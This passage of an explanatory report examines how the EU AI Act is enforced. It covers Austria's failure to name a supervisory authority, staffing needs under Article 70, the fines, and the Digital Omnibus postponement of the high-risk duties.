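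## Who can enforce the rules

In the October 2021 broadcast, the moderator Gerald Groß asked Köszegi whether AI was too much for politicians and the officials who have to deal with it. She admitted to some worry. According to the transcript from Parlament Österreich, she said that once the regulation applied, Austria's authorities would need a range of people able to assess AI systems, and that these people would have to understand the technology, not just use it. She added that AI research still had basic problems with explainability and transparency, on which even the experts disagreed.

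A government can solve the staffing problem with money and training, but it can't settle the disagreement among experts that way. Suppose an official wants to know why the CV-screening tool gave a woman a low score. Engineers have several methods for estimating which parts of a CV lowered the score, and two methods can give different answers. Even a well-trained official will still have to decide whether the provider's explanation is good enough.

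The members of parliament in the studio talked mostly about their own competence, and nobody took up the question of who would staff the authorities. Petra Oberrauner of the Social Democrats thought such competence was too much to ask of a politician and relied on advisers. Maria Theresia Niss of the conservative ÖVP mentioned a short digital skills course that parliament and TU Wien had offered to members.

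The adopted Act addresses the concern Köszegi raised in 2021. Article 70 requires every member state to give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks, though the Act doesn't say how many people are enough. Member states must also report to the Commission on their authorities' funding and staff.

### From the provider's own check to a fine

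Enforcement begins with the provider, which carries out the conformity assessment itself for most uses on the Annex III list, including recruitment. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No official has to examine a recruitment tool before it goes on sale, so the provider's own staff must have the expertise to assess it at this stage.

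Some systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. A provider of biometric systems must use one if it has not fully applied harmonised standards. The body that already assesses a medical device usually assesses the AI in it too. A national notifying authority approves and monitors these assessors, so it needs officials who can judge whether an assessor is competent to test AI.

Harmonised standards are meant to make all these checks easier. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A standard can specify how to measure accuracy, and a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement it covers. Köszegi said in 2021 that Europe needed standards as well as regulation.

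Standards also help with the disagreement among experts. If a committee agrees on a test for bias, an official only has to check whether the provider ran it properly. But the committee may choose a weak test, and large companies can spare engineers for years of meetings more easily than charities or trade unions can. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards, but they missed the April 2025 deadline.

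The market surveillance authority needs the most expertise. It can order corrections and take systems off the market. It can also demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks are not enough. It can overrule a provider that has wrongly declared its system harmless. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority, which has to judge whether the complaint is worth pursuing.

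The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the models' providers, test the models itself and order changes, and the Commission can impose fines. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to risks. This division is sensible, since few countries of Austria's size could afford a team to test the largest models. Austria oversees the systems that companies and public offices build on these models, although the Commission proposed in November 2025 to give the AI Office some of those too, where one company makes both the model and the system.

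The Act sets these maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine | Who imposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover | National authorities or courts |
| High-risk and transparency duties | 15 million euros or 3 percent | National authorities or courts |
| False or misleading information to authorities | 7.5 million euros or 1 percent | National authorities or courts |
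| Duties for general-purpose models | 15 million euros or 3 percent | The Commission |

The limit is the higher of the two amounts, except that under the national rules it is the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. Each state also decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so an employment office might face no fine for a breach that would cost a private recruiter millions. An authority has to prove a breach before it can fine anyone. A company facing a fine of 15 million euros can afford excellent experts, and the authority needs people who can argue with them.

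### Austria without an authority

The best evidence on expertise in the Austrian state comes from the Court of Audit (Rechnungshof). *Trustworthy AI in the federal administration* (2025), the court's summary of its June 2025 report, counts 35 AI applications and projects in four federal ministries as of June 2024. Many descriptions of these applications gave no risk classification. The government had no complete overview of its AI applications and, despite many AI committees, no overall coordination. Only the Finance Ministry employed staff specially trained in AI.

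The audit mainly covered 2021 to 2023 and examined ministries that use AI rather than bodies that supervise it. But a new authority would want to recruit some of its staff from the civil service, and the auditors found few suitable people there. They called hiring staff with AI expertise central to future planning. They also wanted the government to commit ministries to the principles of trustworthy AI, because the government's 2023 ethics guide was not binding. That would move the administration from guidelines to rules, as the EU had just done.

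The Rechnungshof reminded the government that it had to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority by August 2025. The government missed the deadline. The consultant Januschewsky (2026) writes in *KI-Strategie Österreich* that Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, admitted the delay that summer and promised a solution by the end of the summer.

Austria has an AI Service Desk at the regulator RTR, but it has no supervisory powers. The opposition Greens said in a July press release (Grüne, 2026) that the desk had existed since early 2024 and could have become the new authority if the government had given it powers and resources. They blamed a year of quarrels over who should be in charge.

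Süleyman Zorba, the Greens' spokesman on digital policy, had been in the studio with Köszegi in 2021, when his party was in government. Groß asked him whether one ministry should be responsible for AI. Zorba said no, because AI affects social policy, energy, transport and many other areas. That was a fair point about policy, but someone still had to decide which ministry would supervise AI. In April 2026, Zorba and other members of parliament formally asked the government why nobody had made that decision.

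The answers came on 2 June. Stocker (2026), the federal chancellor, wrote that the government was still coordinating a draft implementing law, which would also contain the rules on penalties. He could give no figures for staff or money because talks on the law and the budget were continuing. Babler (2026), the vice-chancellor and minister for media, answered all fifteen questions with one sentence saying his ministry was not responsible.

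Zorba had also asked who was checking AI in banks and personnel departments in the meantime. Stocker replied that the AI Act adds to existing supervision and does not replace it, and that the high-risk duties did not yet apply. He also pointed to bodies that Austria had been naming under Article 77 since November 2024. They can request information about AI systems when they investigate violations of fundamental rights.

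This is a reasonable answer for high-risk systems, since an authority can't enforce duties that haven't begun. It doesn't cover the prohibited practices, which have been illegal since February 2025. The Article 77 bodies also depend on a market surveillance authority, which Austria doesn't have. If a provider's documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has violated someone's rights, these bodies have to ask that authority to organise a technical test.

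The gap became more serious on 2 August 2026, when the transparency duties began to apply. The day before, the Federal Chancellery announced a uniform AI label for the federal administration, starting with its new chatbot "ida" (Bundeskanzleramt, *Pröll*, 2026). Private companies had the same kind of duty, but there was no Austrian authority to check on them. The human rights organisation SOS Mitmensch (2026) tried to file a complaint about unlabelled deepfakes in early October. The RTR service desk replied that Austria had no office to receive it.

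In September the National Council passed a law that allows more automation in public offices. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), it provides a legal basis for chatbots that help with applications, for fully automated decisions, and for benefits that people receive without applying. The state thus gave itself wider scope to use AI before it had appointed anyone to supervise that use, though much of the automation may be simple software that poses little risk.

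On 21 November Pröll said he was confident of setting up an AI complaints office by the end of the year. News.at's *Pröll* (2026) reports that the coalition parties had disagreed about its basic structure. Pröll wanted to avoid many bodies with overlapping responsibilities, while NEOS, a liberal coalition partner, wanted a single authority for all digital matters. Either approach could work, but News.at gives no staffing figures, and an office that only collects complaints would not satisfy Article 70.

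In a further press release on 1 December, the Greens said that Austria still had no authority and was one of three member states without a basis for enforcing a new ban on "nudify" apps, which create sexualised deepfakes (Grüne, 2026). The ban took effect the next day. The Greens have an obvious interest in making the government look bad, but Pröll's remarks ten days earlier confirm their main point. Their claim that women were left unprotected goes a little too far, because people who spread such images may still be breaking other laws. Austria lacks an authority that can act under the AI Act against the company offering the app.

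Germany also missed the deadline. Its parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled the vote on the implementing bill for 11 June 2026, ten months later, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*.

In 2021, Köszegi worried that authorities would not find enough people who understood AI. Austria has no such authority, so her concern has not yet been tested there. The sources found do not include her views on the missing authority, the later deadlines or deregulation in general, though she may have spoken about them elsewhere.

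### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU has since given everyone more time to meet the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states' governments reached a first deal in May 2026. According to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026), the deal weakened some duties for industry and postponed them considerably. It also added the ban on nudify apps. The amendment is now law, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists this ban as the ninth prohibited practice.

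| Rules | Start under the 2024 text | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Ban on nudify apps | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Postponed; the Commission proposed 2 December 2027 at the latest |
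| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Postponed; the Commission proposed 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin once standards and other aids were ready, but no later than the dates in the table. Bergt (2026) confirmed in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* at the end of July that the EU had postponed important rules. No source found confirms that the final text kept the exact dates the Commission had proposed.

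The main argument for delay is that the standards are missing. Without them, the provider of the CV tool would have to guess what level of accuracy a regulator will accept. A large company can pay lawyers to make that guess, while a small one may give up on the product. Authorities would also have to guess, and those in Vienna and Madrid might reach different answers. If untrained staff had enforced the duties on time, they could have made bad decisions that courts later overturned.

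One argument against delay is that it can leave the people these systems judge with less protection. A woman whom the CV tool rejects in 2027 may have to do without the logs and bias checks that the 2024 text required from August 2026. She can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the Act was supposed to make those laws easier to use. Companies that prepared on time also lose some of their advantage over those that waited.

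Delaying the duties for high-risk systems would also increase the number that qualify for an exemption. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is largely exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission proposed moving the cut-off for this exemption along with the start date, so a private recruiter could buy an unassessed CV tool shortly before the new date and go on using it for years.

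If Austria uses the extra time to set up an authority, hire engineers and lawyers, and train them on the new standards, enforcement in 2028 could be better than it would have been in 2026. But its record so far is poor. The government had a year after the Act entered into force to name its authorities, and 16 months after the deadline it had still not named one.
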